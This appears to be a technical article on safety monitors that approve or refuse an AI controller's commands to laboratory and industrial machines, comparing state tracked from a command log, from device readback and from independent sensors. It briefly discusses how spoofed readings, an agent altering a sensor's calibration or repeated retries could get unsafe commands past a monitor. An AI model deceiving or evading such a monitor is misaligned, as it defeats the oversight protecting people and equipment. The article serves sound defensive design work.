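# How a Safety Monitor Tracks a Machine's State: Its Own Sensors or the Log of Approved Commands

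## What a command monitor must know about the machine

A command monitor sits between a controller and a machine and approves or refuses each command before it reaches the machine. Engineers have protected aircraft and industrial plants in roughly this way for decades, but the controller may now be a language model running a laboratory instrument or a factory line. To judge a command, the monitor needs the machine's current state, which it can calculate from the commands it has already approved or measure with its own sensors.

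For example, a laboratory cell might have a 20-litre vessel. A feed pump delivers 2 litres a minute into the vessel, a drain lets liquid out at least that fast, a heater warms the contents, and a door gives people access to the cell. Liquid covers the heating element once the vessel holds 5 litres. An AI model runs the cell under four rules: the vessel must not overflow, the heater must not run with its element uncovered, the contents must stay below 80 °C, and the door must stay shut while the heater is on.

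"Feed on" is harmless while the drain is open, because liquid leaves as fast as it arrives, and "close drain" is harmless while the pump is off. If both commands are sent, in either order, an empty vessel fills in ten minutes and then overflows if no "feed off" follows. A list of forbidden commands would not prevent the spill, because neither command belongs on it. Almost any recipe needs to close the drain at some point, and turning on the feed is safe when the drain is open.

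A cleverer checker does not help either, if it receives only the command. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives a short proof. If the right verdict on a command differs between two machine states, a check that receives only the text gets the same input in both, so it returns the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. Guessing at random does no better, because a check that is right in the first state with probability q is right in the second with probability 1 − q, an average of one half. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the vessel in the cell. "Open inlet valve for filling" should be approved when the tank is 50% full and refused when it is 96% full, which in the cell would be 10 litres and 19.2 litres.

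They also tested four small open-weight language models on fifteen such pairs. Given the text alone, one model approved everything and another refused everything. The second scored 32 points higher on plain accuracy, only because more of the test cases called for refusal, and neither got any pair right. When the safety rules were added to the prompt, the models still solved none of the pairs. When the machine state was added, the four models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the fifteen pairs. An ordinary program that applied the rules solved all fifteen, but the same rules had produced the answer key. The scores are weak evidence about larger models, but the proof holds for any model. The tests also supplied clean, complete and current state, which is rarely available on a real machine.

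The monitor has to keep a *world state*, a record of the physical facts its rules depend on. For the cell, these are the liquid level, the temperature, and the condition of the feed, drain, heater and door. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) keeps a larger record for robots in a simulated laboratory: the substance, volume, temperature and capacity of every container, plus the robot's own position and motion. Before each action, its guard selects the rules for that kind of action, then passes, modifies or blocks the action. For example, it enforces a written rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) by checking what the destination container already holds. A simulator can supply the volume in a container on request, but the designer of a real cell has to decide where to get that value.

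The record must also let the monitor look ahead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that break no rule at present from the smaller set in which the machine can still avoid breaking one. Its example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. If the feed pump takes three seconds to stop, it delivers another 0.1 litre after the stop command, so a vessel filling past 19.95 litres will exceed its limit even if the pump is told to stop immediately. A monitor that acts only when a command arrives would miss this. It needs either its own stop line to the pump or feed commands that carry an end time. Feed commands in the cell do carry one, as in "feed for 3 minutes" rather than "feed on".

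### Proposed, approved, reported, real

It is easy to confuse the command the model proposes, the command the monitor approves, the state the device reports and the physical state of the machine. Suppose the vessel is empty and the drain is closed. The model proposes 12 minutes of feed, and the monitor rejects the command because 24 litres will not fit. The model then proposes 3 minutes, and the monitor approves. The pump's controller counts the turns of its own motor and reports a normal run, but a kink in the hose has halved the flow.

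| | In this episode | Level it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Command first proposed | Feed for 12 minutes | 24 litres |
| Command approved | Feed for 3 minutes | 6 litres |
| State the pump reports | 3 minutes at 2 litres a minute | 6 litres |
| Physical state | 3 minutes at 1 litre a minute | 3 litres |

If the model now sends a command to turn on the heater, a monitor that relies on its own approvals or on the pump's report will approve it, because the recorded level is 6 litres, above the 5-litre mark. But the heating element is actually uncovered. The same error is harmless for the overflow rule, since the vessel has more room than the record shows.

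*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into software that lets language models run devices. The system records a device's acknowledgement as part of the request's history, but not as evidence that anything physical happened. In the paper's simulated heating task, the command counts as achieved only after three consecutive fresh readings between 79 and 81 °C from a sensor separate from the heater. A response can also wrongly report failure when the requested state already holds, as in some cases in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026).

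A missing reply is even harder to handle. If the answer to "feed for 3 minutes" never arrives, the vessel may have gained 6 litres or nothing, and repeating the command could bring the total added to 12 litres or 6. Li and colleagues prove that when a controller can't observe which case occurred, it can't simultaneously guarantee that it never falsely claims success, never duplicates an action, and eventually finishes the job. To guarantee all three, it needs more information or a device that recognises duplicate requests.

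This distinction matters in practice for the equipment interfaces now coming into use. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification through which AI agents operate devices such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. Each device gets a driver with simple commands like "read" (get temperature) and "write" (set temperature). To a monitor, a "write" is a proposed command. A "read" of the equipment's own condition returns a report that has passed through its electronics and software. The driver also produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will apply. These limits are useful, but a limit on one device cannot prevent the feed-and-drain hazard, because the pump stays within its rated flow and the drain valve is allowed to close.

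Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that the standard works with any AI model, though only a handful of companies have access so far. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude still needs expert oversight in physical matters. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to tell Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. Agents can chain driver commands into scripts that run without reasoning between steps, so a monitor may have to judge a long sequence at machine speed.

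### Three sources for the world state

*Command-log reconstruction* calculates the present state from a known starting state, a model of what each command does, and the command log, the ordered record of approved commands with their times. In the episode above, it gives 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 litres. The method assumes that the starting state was right, every command had its modelled effect and nothing else changed the vessel. Small violations of these assumptions add up, and the growth in error over time is called drift.

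*Device readback* is the state that the controlled equipment reports through its own electronics and software. Readback is reliable only if those parts work, which is a problem when the monitor is supervising that same equipment. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical silent failure, in which an incubator whose calibration has lapsed keeps reporting the set temperature while the chamber is at a different one.

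An *independent sensor* is one that the monitor reads directly and that shares as little as possible with the controlled equipment. A scale under the vessel, wired only to the monitor, would have shown 3 kilograms for 3 litres of water, and the monitor would have kept the heater off. This relies on the scale working, weight being a good stand-in for level, and nobody spoofing the scale (deliberately making it report something false). A monitor can also combine several sources into one estimate (sensor fusion), but this adds code that has to be correct.

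### Why the trusted part stays small

The monitor is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified mechanism guards a complex controller that nobody can verify to the same standard. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to Sha's Simplex architecture of 2001, where a decision module switches control to a verified fallback whenever the system nears the edge of its safe region. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a student pilot in an F-16. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled it level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Because the mechanism makes no assumptions about how the controller works, it doesn't become harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and it doesn't need to be verified again when the controller is replaced.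 It does depend on the machine's state, which is one of its two inputs, and on a model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly.

The *trusted layer* is the hardware and code that must be correct for the safety claim to hold. The term comes from computer security, where NIST's glossary entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. SPARTA's *AC-25*, a control in a security catalogue for spacecraft, calls for a checking mechanism that resists tampering, runs on every request and is "small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". The cell's overflow check meets the last condition. With the drain closed and L litres in the vessel, a request for t minutes of feed passes if L + 2t ≤ 20. If the level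 is measured in tenths of a litre and the time in whole seconds up to ten minutes, there are about 120,000 combinations, and a tester can run every one, which nobody can do when a language model is the judge.

However, the check is only as good as the value of L, and whatever supplies L becomes part of the trusted layer. Reconstruction adds the model of every command, readback adds the pump's firmware, and a scale adds its wiring, its amplifier and the code that converts kilograms to litres. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point mathematically: if the admission check is deterministic, all the statistical risk in admitting commands comes from the estimate of the state. The paper also shows why a probabilistic check is a poor idea. Language-model agents routinely retry after a refusal. If the check passes any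 one bad proposal with probability 5%, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty.

The second result limits how accurate a monitor can be when its readings don't fully distinguish two states that need opposite verdicts. Let α be the chance of letting an unsafe command through, β the chance of failing to allow a safe one, and δ the total-variation distance between the readings that the two states produce, which is 0 if the readings look identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then α + β + δ ≥ 1. Suppose a very noisy level sensor separates 10 litres from 19.2 litres with δ = 0.1. A monitor that tolerates a 1% chance of wrong approval must then turn down the safe request at least 89% of the time. At δ = 0, the monitor is in the same position as the text-only check. Better information about the vessel loosens the limit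 by raising δ, but better rules do not change it.

### Faults and attacks

Suppose the command log gives 6 litres and the scale shows 3. In a *sensor fault*, the machine has done what the log implies and the scale is wrong, perhaps because it has stuck. In an *actuator fault*, the scale is right and the pump or its hose has failed to deliver the other 3 litres. In an *attack*, somebody has deliberately falsified a reading or interfered with the equipment. All three can produce the same 3-litre disagreement, and guessing the cause wrongly is dangerous. If the scale has stuck but the monitor resets its record to 3 litres, the monitor will allow 17 more, and the vessel will end up with 23.

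Li and colleagues sensibly leave the outcome of a physical action open when an observation is missing, stale or conflicting, rather than counting the action as failed, until better evidence arrives. That is enough for many faults. An attack is harder to handle because the attacker can pick the figure that gets a particular command approved, such as 5.5 litres just before a request for the heater, whereas a stuck scale shows the same figure whatever command comes next.

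Designers therefore have to state which of these the monitor is meant to withstand. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a language model controlling a trapped-ion physics apparatus. It assumes that the model has no malice but may still issue unsafe commands, either because it reasons badly or because hostile text in a log or error message has misled it. Every call passes through a filter that does not rely on the model's cooperation. The assumption does not cover an agent that sets out to deceive the monitor, for instance by altering the calibration of a sensor it can write to. For faults, a designer can estimate how often scales stick and how often hoses kink and, if the two are independent, multiply the rates to estimate how often both happen together. An attacker can cause both at once, so multiplying the rates no longer gives a usable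 estimate.

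## Rebuilding the state from approved commands

Command-log reconstruction needs no hardware beyond the monitor itself. Most of the difficulty comes from commands that take time, and from restarts.

### Variables, conditions and effects

The monitor tracks the quantities in the rules and whatever affects them. For the cell, these are level, temperature, feed, drain, heater and door. Some rules also need a timer or a counter. *Monitoring Security of Networked Control Systems* (McParland, Peisert and Scaglione, 2014) discusses a generator with limits on how fast and how often it can change speed, and a monitor can't enforce the limit on how often from the present speed alone.

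"Element covered" should stay off the list, because it follows from the level, and a record that stores both can contradict itself. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), a formal treatment of the software around AI agents, separates facts that persist until something changes them, such as the door's position, from facts that must be derived again in every state, such as "covered". The paper's term for this persistence is inertia. It lets the monitor keep treating the door as shut for an hour in which no door command arrives. If someone pushes the door open during that hour, the record won't show it.

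Each command then gets a precondition, which must hold before the monitor approves it, and an effect on the record. Suppose that a motor opens and shuts the cell's door on command. With the drain shut, and the temperature rule left aside for now, the entries are:

| Command | Precondition | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | Heater off | Door open |
| Close door | None | Door shut after 5 seconds |
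| Feed for t minutes | Level after all approved feed, plus 2t, is at most 20 litres | Level rises by 2 litres a minute until the run ends |
| Stop feed | None | Flow ends after 3 seconds |
| Heater on | Door shut and at least 5 litres in the vessel now | Heater on |
| Heater off | None | Heater off |

The drain needs two more entries. "Open drain" requires the heater to be off, because the falling level would uncover the heating element. "Close drain" requires room in the vessel for all the feed still to come. This condition lets the monitor prevent the feed-and-drain overflow whether the feed command or "Close drain" arrives first.

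### The starting state and the order of updates

An initial error carries through to every later figure, so somebody has to check the starting state against the machine. For the cell, a technician can open the drain, see that the vessel is empty, and note the positions of the door and the heater switch.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version in RoBridge, a service that lets a language-model agent run a chemistry robot remotely. The agent proposes a layout of vials. A technician at the robot edits the layout until it matches the vials actually there, then signs off with a name and PIN. RoBridge won't run any chemistry before the sign-off, and the sign-off window has no network connection, so the agent can't reach it. The record also needs a third value, besides true and false, for facts nobody has checked. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026)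 marks such facts "unknown" and never treats an inventory record as established fact.

Every later update should follow the same order. The monitor tests the command against the record, works out the next state, writes the command and its time to the log on disk, and only then sends the command to the machine. If the power fails just before the command is sent, the log contains a command that may never have run, and somebody can check whether it did. If the monitor sent the command before logging it, a power failure could leave no record of a command the machine had run, so nobody would know to check.

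### Timed, overlapping and cancelled commands

A 5-minute feed has delivered nothing at the moment of approval, but it has already used up 10 litres of the vessel's room. The monitor therefore needs two levels: the litres in the vessel now, and the litres that it will hold once all the approved feed has run. The heater rule uses the level now, and the overflow rule uses the level to come. Here is a short run with the drain shut throughout:

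| Time (min:s) | Request and verdict | Door | Feed | Heater | Litres now | Litres to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Verified start | Open | Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| 0:00 | Feed for 5 minutes: approved | Open | On | Off | 0 | 10 |
| 1:00 | Heater on: refused, door open and too little liquid | Open | On | Off | 2 | 10 |
| 1:30 | Close door: approved | Closing | On | Off | 3 | 10 |
| 2:00 | Heater on: refused, too little liquid | Shut | On | Off | 4 | 10 |
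| 3:00 | Heater on: approved | Shut | On | On | 6 | 10 |
| 3:30 | Feed for 6 minutes: refused, 22 litres | Shut | On | On | 7 | 10 |
| 4:00 | Stop feed: approved | Shut | Stopping | On | 8 | 8.1 |
| 4:30 | Open door: refused, heater on | Shut | Off | On | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The verdict at 3:30 depends on how the pump handles a second command during a run. If it finishes the old run before starting the new one, the total is 10 + 12 = 22 litres. If it replaces the old run with the new one, the total is 7 + 12 = 19 litres, which fits. The table assumes that the pump queues its runs, which the designer of a real cell would have to confirm in the driver's documentation or by testing the pump.

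A similar ambiguity affects settings. McParland and colleagues note that a command can write either an absolute value or a change in value. If "set to 60 °C" gets lost, the next "set to" command corrects the record, but a lost "raise by 5 °C" leaves the record wrong until somebody measures the temperature.

The stop command at 4:00 frees 1.9 of the 2 litres that the monitor still had set aside, since the pump delivers the last 0.1 litre while it stops. If the pump never acknowledges the stop, it may have stopped or kept running, so the monitor should use 8 litres for the heater rule and 10 for the overflow rule. If a command is cancelled while it is still waiting in the monitor, the monitor can release the full amount set aside for it, because nothing has reached the machine.

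Rebuilding the state from commands depends on a clock that never jumps. An ordinary computer clock can skip forwards or backwards when it synchronises with a time server, and a one-minute skip during a feed would make the calculated level wrong by 2 litres. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) therefore requires monotonic timestamps, which only increase, across camera frames, device telemetry and actions. It also requires each action to have a completion signal as well as preconditions, so that the end of a run isn't inferred from timing alone.

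### Levels, temperatures and volumes

For quantities that change continuously, the general form of the update is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

where x(k) is the state at time step k, u(k) is the set of commands in force during that step, and f is the model of the machine. With the drain shut and steps of one second, the level follows L(k+1) = L(k) + p(k)/30, where p(k) is 1 while the pump delivers liquid and 0 otherwise. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, give the common linear version, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) plus a random disturbance, where A and B are matrices that describe the machine. A monitor that works from commands alone has to leave the disturbance out, since it has no measurement that would reveal it.

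Calculating the temperature takes slightly more physics. If the heater delivers 2 kilowatts and a litre of water takes 4.2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, each second of heating adds 2/(4.2L) degrees. With 8.1 litres in the vessel, that is about 3.5 °C a minute, so water at 20 °C reaches the 80 °C limit after 17 minutes. "Heater on" therefore needs an end time for the same reason as "feed on", unless the monitor has its own line to switch the heater off. The formula leaves out heat lost to the room, so the predicted temperature is too high, which is the safe direction for an error. However, the formula divides by the recorded level, L, so if the vessel holds half as much water as recorded, the water warms twice as fast as predicted.

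Liquid-handling software applies the same arithmetic to many small containers, subtracting what a pipette or syringe draws from one vial and adding it to the next. In the flow-chemistry campaign that Möller and colleagues report, each run used 65 microlitres of starting material, so the software would subtract 1,495 microlitres over the 23 experiments. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) puts container capacities into a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, and checks proposed runs against them before execution. The system also keeps a history for each well, so that a scientist can match its contents to the code and the video. These volumes are calculated from recorded transfers, so a vial listed at 500 microlitres may hold less if it started half full or has leaked.

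### After a restart

Suppose the monitor loses power at 3:15 in the table and comes back at 6:00. The vessel now holds 10 litres if the pump kept running, or about 6.5 if the pump lost power too. The heater may have been on for three minutes or for fifteen seconds. The saved record is accurate for 3:15, but the monitor can't determine the state at 6:00 from that record alone.

Designers should decide how the machine itself behaves on a restart. *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a guide for programmers of the industrial controllers known as PLCs, recommends defining a safe state in advance, in which each output switches on, switches off or keeps its previous setting. In the cell, the feed and heater should switch off. The monitor should then mark the level and temperature as unknown and refuse to feed or heat until somebody establishes them again. Without a level sensor, the easiest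 way to do this is to open the drain, which empties even a full vessel within ten minutes but loses the batch. A technician can then confirm that the level is zero and begin a new log.

RoBridge reconciles its saved state with reality each time it starts. If the earlier process died mid-campaign, the experiment can't still be running, so RoBridge puts the robot in an error state instead of "resuming a fiction", as Möller and colleagues put it. It also marks the unfinished runs as failed and requires a new technician sign-off. RoBridge is less strict after hands-on maintenance. When the operator releases the robot, RoBridge restores its earlier phase, so a robot that was ready before becomes ready again. This would be a mistake in a cell that relied only on its command log, because the log doesn't record what people did by hand. The monitor in such a cell should treat maintenance like a restart.

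### The case for reconstruction

The code can be very small. The cell's command table takes a few dozen lines, and the trusted layer needs no sensor drivers, filters or calibration data.

Replay is also exact, because the same starting state, log and model always give the same result. After an accident, an investigator can therefore recompute the record as it stood at any moment and check each verdict. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* calls for slightly more than a command log. It wants the raw inputs, the compiled device commands, the bytes the devices returned and the safety decisions, all linked to the same episode. RoBridge also makes its log hard to falsify. Each entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the robot's state before and after the change, and another of the previous entry, so an alteration breaks the chain from that point on. Replay is also useful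 before an accident. For *LabGuard*, Yang and colleagues ran their compiled rules over scripted sequences of states, without a robot.

A monitor that rebuilds the state from approved commands has no sensor input for an attacker to falsify. Urbina and colleagues describe a design for a chemical plant that uses reconstruction as a fallback for this reason. When the detector flags readings as possibly false, the controller estimates the state from the expected effects of its own commands instead of from the sensors. The designers required that a false alarm never drive the tank's pressure above 3,000 kilopascals. An attacker can still alter the log or send commands to the machine by a route that bypasses the monitor, so the designer has to prevent both.

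Finally, before a command runs, the method predicts the state it will produce. Even a monitor with good sensors needs a model to do this, because a scale can show that the vessel holds 7 litres but not that it will hold 22 after the next feed.

Looking ahead is harder when the AI model submits a whole script. The trapped-ion system in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* runs each script in a simulator and checks every hardware operation against preset limits. Whenever a script takes a measurement, the simulator returns a fixed result. For example, its photon counter always reads zero. If a script does one thing when the count is zero and another when it is high, the simulation covers only the first. The system can therefore reliably check only scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements, and it rejects scripts in which it detects such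 a dependence.

Simulating every branch doesn't work for every script. Ten yes-or-no measurements give 1,024 paths, and a loop that repeats until a reading is right has no fixed number of paths. In the cell, the script might read the temperature and, if it is below 60 °C, heat for another 5 minutes. A monitor that checks each command as it arrives avoids the problem, because by then the script has taken its branch. But it can't guarantee at the start that the recipe will run to the end, and refusing a command halfway through may leave the vessel full of hot liquid.

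### RABIT: prediction followed by a status check

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of much of this procedure in a working laboratory, the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia. A robot arm there carries vials between a dosing device, a hotplate, a centrifuge and other instruments. The RABIT software intercepts the commands in researchers' Python scripts to catch programming mistakes, which can be expensive. For example, the dosing device's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it.

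The team sorted the equipment into four types: containers, robot arms, dosing systems and "action devices" such as heaters and shakers. Each type has its own state variables, preconditions and effects. The team drew the rules from three months of recorded commands, existing scripts and conversations with the researchers. Eleven rules are general, and one of these, that a device with a door should start only when the door is shut, closely resembles the cell's door rule. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, such as the rule that solid should be added to a container before liquid.

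RABIT then works as follows:

1. At the start, it asks every device for its status and stores the answers as the current state.
2. It intercepts the next command. If the current state doesn't meet the preconditions, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
3. If the command moves a robot arm, it checks the path for collisions in a simulator. Without a simulator, it checks only that the destination is free.
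4. It calculates the state that the command should produce, then runs the command.
5. It asks every device for its status again. If the answers differ from the prediction, it stops and reports a malfunction. Otherwise the answers become the new current state.

The paper presents RABIT as monitoring command sequences instead of sensor data, but its last step is to read the devices' own reports of their state. These reports replace each prediction after one command, so errors don't build up in anything that a device reports correctly. RABIT therefore doesn't test how long a record built from commands alone would stay accurate.

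The team first broke each rule on purpose, in the simulator or on a testbed of cheap robot arms and cardboard mock-ups, and RABIT caught every violation. Then a collaborator, acting as a naive programmer, made 16 potentially unsafe changes to working scripts, usually by adding, deleting or altering a line or two. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page from Systopia, the research group that built the testbed, lists a typical script: open the dosing device's door, put the vial in, close the door, dose, open the door, and take the vial to the shaker. If the second "open door" command is missing, the arm hits the door.

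| Version | Bugs caught, of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RABIT as first built | 8 | 50% |
| After the team's changes | 12 | 75% |
| With the simulator as well | 13 | 81% |

Some of the changes corrected the model of the machine. In one test, a vial held by the arm hit the platform because RABIT had checked the clearance of the bare arm. The team made RABIT count the held object as part of the arm. They also stopped two arms from colliding by letting only one move at a time, or by putting a virtual wall between them. The simulator added a case in which an arm silently skipped a move that it couldn't compute.

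RABIT caught all six of the bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, and it raised no false alarms. False alarms matter to researchers, and another laboratory at the university had given up its safety sensors partly because they were so frequent. Still, 16 bugs from one collaborator are a small sample, and the team warns against treating the 81% detection rate as the chance of catching unsafe behaviour in real use. The checks added about 0.03 seconds (1.5%) to a command. With the simulator, the delay was about 2 seconds (112%), mostly because of its graphical interface.

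RABIT never caught the experiments that ran without a vial. The collaborator deleted the call that picks up the vial, and the arm went through the rest of the script with an empty gripper. The same thing happens if the commands to open and close the gripper are in the wrong order. Wattoo and colleagues say RABIT missed these errors because it had no camera or gripper pressure sensor to detect whether the arm was holding anything.

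A strict record of the state built from the command log should have caught the deleted "pick object" call, because RABIT's rules allow "place object" only when the arm is holding something. It could also have caught the swapped gripper commands if it tracked whether the gripper was open or closed, as well as the pick-up call. But if the arm closes its gripper on an empty slot in the rack, the log looks the same as in a successful run, and only a sensor would reveal the difference.

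### Later laboratory systems, and C2

The laboratory systems that followed RABIT keep the conditions and effects, but an AI model now often proposes the actions. *LabEvolver* (2026) checks that each action is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically feasible. It stops an arm from taking the pH meter, for example, while the arm is still holding a test tube. It updates the state as s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t), y(t+1)), where s is the state, a the action and y the feedback from the equipment. Rebuilding the state from approved commands alone would leave out y. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang and colleagues keep one central record for the whole laboratory. They check parameter ranges and the order of steps before an experiment starts, and check conditions such as occupancy and calibration status at run time.

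*LabGuard* reduces the work of writing the rules by compiling written laboratory rules into a fixed set of check types. With RABIT, one Hein Lab researcher needed about three hours to enter the device details and a single custom rule, and the team spent another four hours debugging the entries. One error was a minus sign in a location. If a monitor depends on its model, such an error can cause wrong approvals until someone notices it.

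C2, which McLaughlin presented in *CPS* (2013), applies a similar check to industrial machinery. It stands between the machines and the human operators and embedded controllers that command them, and decides whether each operation is allowed given the behaviour of nearby devices. In tests on six representative control systems, it added less than 3.5% overhead. C2 gets device state from the plant's physical sensors rather than reconstructing it from a command log. Urbina and colleagues point out that it can't detect forged sensor data, and that it also needs trustworthy actuators, an assumption McLaughlin doesn't list. The tests therefore show that checking commands against state can be fast, but they give little evidence on whether a log could supply that state. McLaughlin (2015), in *Blocking unsafe behaviors in control systems through static and dynamic policy enforcement*, later argued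 that building a small trusted layer into the controller itself is simpler and more effective than placing no trust in the controller. Only somebody who can choose or redesign the controller can do this.

C2 also deals with the danger that any monitor can create by refusing a command. RABIT stops the whole experiment at the first violation, as the Hein Lab recommended, although its designers note that this could leave an arm holding a volatile substance where a person might bump into it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) goes further and rejects every action after a halt. In the cell, that would block "heater off", which could leave the heater on unless the halt also cut its power. McLaughlin designed C2 so that denying a slightly wrong but legitimate operation would not cause unsafe behaviour. The cell's command table does this in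 a simple way, by giving "stop feed" and "heater off" no preconditions, so the monitor allows them whatever state it has recorded.

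## When an approved command does not have its expected effect

The state calculated from a command log can be wrong even when every entry in the log is correct. In the runs that RABIT missed, for example, the arm went through its script without holding a vial. A command may never run, an actuator may jam or complete only part of an action, or something the log doesn't record may change the machine's state.

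### Four failures in the cell

Each row below starts from a correct record. The last column gives the simplest measurement that would reveal the failure.

| What goes wrong | State implied by the log | What the machine does | Cheapest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feed for 3 minutes" never reaches the pump | 6 litres | The pump stays still and the vessel stays empty | Current in the pump's power cable |
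| A stray hose blocks the door as it closes | Door shut | The motor pushes, but the door stops half open | A switch that the door presses only when fully shut |
| A kink halves the flow | 6 litres | The vessel receives 3 litres | Weight of the vessel |
| A technician pushes the shut door open | Door shut | The door stands open | The same door switch |

A current sensor clips around the cable and never touches the liquid, so it is an easy way to check whether the pump ran. It can't detect the kink, because the motor draws current whether or not liquid arrives. Its reading would be misleading for the jammed door, because the motor draws plenty of current while the door is stuck. The door switch has to be on the frame, where the door presses it. If it were on the motor shaft, a broken coupling could let the shaft turn while the door stayed still.

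When a machine carries out only part of a command, the monitor needs to measure how much was done, not just whether the machine acted. *AutoLab* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wireless-network test site where experimenters order mobile robots to a destination. The site's management system estimates each robot's location from camera images, not from the movement commands. In one run, it detected a large movement error and sent corrective moves until the robot was back on its planned path. Small shortfalls are harder to notice. If each feed delivers 1% too little, one run looks normal, but the error grows with every run.

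The monitor can check for a lost command, a jam or a shortfall just after the command should have finished, as RABIT does with its status check. But a technician can open the door an hour later, so the monitor has to read the door switch again just before it approves "heater on", and keep reading it while the heater runs.

The scale would detect a lost feed command, a seized pump, a kinked hose or a jug of water somebody poured in, while the current sensor detects only that the motor had no power. In general, measuring the final result catches more failures than measuring near the start of the chain, but it gives less help in finding the broken part.

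### Two histories, one log

It's tempting to look for a cleverer calculation instead of another sensor. The kinked hose shows why this can't work:

1. The monitor writes each entry before it sends the command, so nothing the machine does in response can alter that entry.
2. Two runs can therefore have identical logs. In both, the vessel starts empty with the drain closed, and at noon the monitor approves 3 minutes of feed. In one run the hose is clear and the vessel receives 6 litres. In the other the hose has a kink and the vessel receives 3.
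3. The starting state, the log and the model of the machine are the same in both runs, so the calculated level is the same too.
4. The real levels differ, so the calculated level is wrong in at least one run.
5. "Heater on" should pass with 6 litres in the vessel and fail with 3, but the monitor gives the same verdict in both runs.

Taukoor and colleagues' proof about checkers that see only a command's text has the same structure, with the text in place of the log. If the real levels in the two runs are a and b, and the level calculated from the log is c, then |c − a| + |c − b| ≥ |a − b|, so at least one error is at least half the difference between the real levels. The best single figure for the two runs is 4.5 litres, which is off by 1.5 litres in both.

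Adding kinks to the model doesn't fix the method, because the monitor then has two possible levels and nothing in the log indicates which is correct. Having a language model read the log doesn't help either, since its answer is calculated from the same entries.

The log of approved commands can still support rules that need only a limit. If the pump can't deliver more than 2 litres a minute and nothing else fills the vessel, the level after the 3-minute feed is between 0 and 6 litres. For the overflow rule, the monitor can safely assume 6 and allow 14 more. For the heater rule, it would have to assume 0, so it would never approve heating. The upper limit also no longer holds once somebody pours in that jug of water.

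However, if the controller is an AI model that can see the vessel, it may detect the low level and request more feed. The two logs would then differ from that request onwards. A monitor could treat the extra request as a hint that something is wrong, but it would then be relying on the model it supervises, and that model's reading of the situation may be wrong.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

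The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, to let some of the water out.

Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. A light in the control room showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. But it had stuck open, and it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. During the first 100 minutes, about 120,000 litres of water, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through the valve and through a drain line that the operators were using. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but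 the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

Other instruments did show evidence of the open valve. One emergency procedure listed 200 °F (93 °C) in the pipe downstream as a sign that the valve was open, and another required operators to close a backup valve (the block valve) at 130 °F (54 °C). However, a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, and the shift supervisor remembered normal readings of about 200 °F. When the pipe reached 285 °F (141 °C) that morning, the supervisor attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. At 4:11 an alarm reported high water in the sump of the containment building, and at 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge. These signs came amid more than 100 alarms.

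The operators were also watching the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water into this tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The operators thought the system was too full, so they shut off one pump and cut the flow to less than 380 litres a minute. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. If the operators had left the pumps running, the stuck valve would not have damaged the core.

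The light and the level gauge misled the operators in different ways. The light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. The gauge correctly measured the water level in the pressuriser, but that level was a poor guide to how much water covered the core. A monitor enforcing the rule "do not reduce emergency cooling while the relief valve is open" would have approved the reduction if it had relied on the light.

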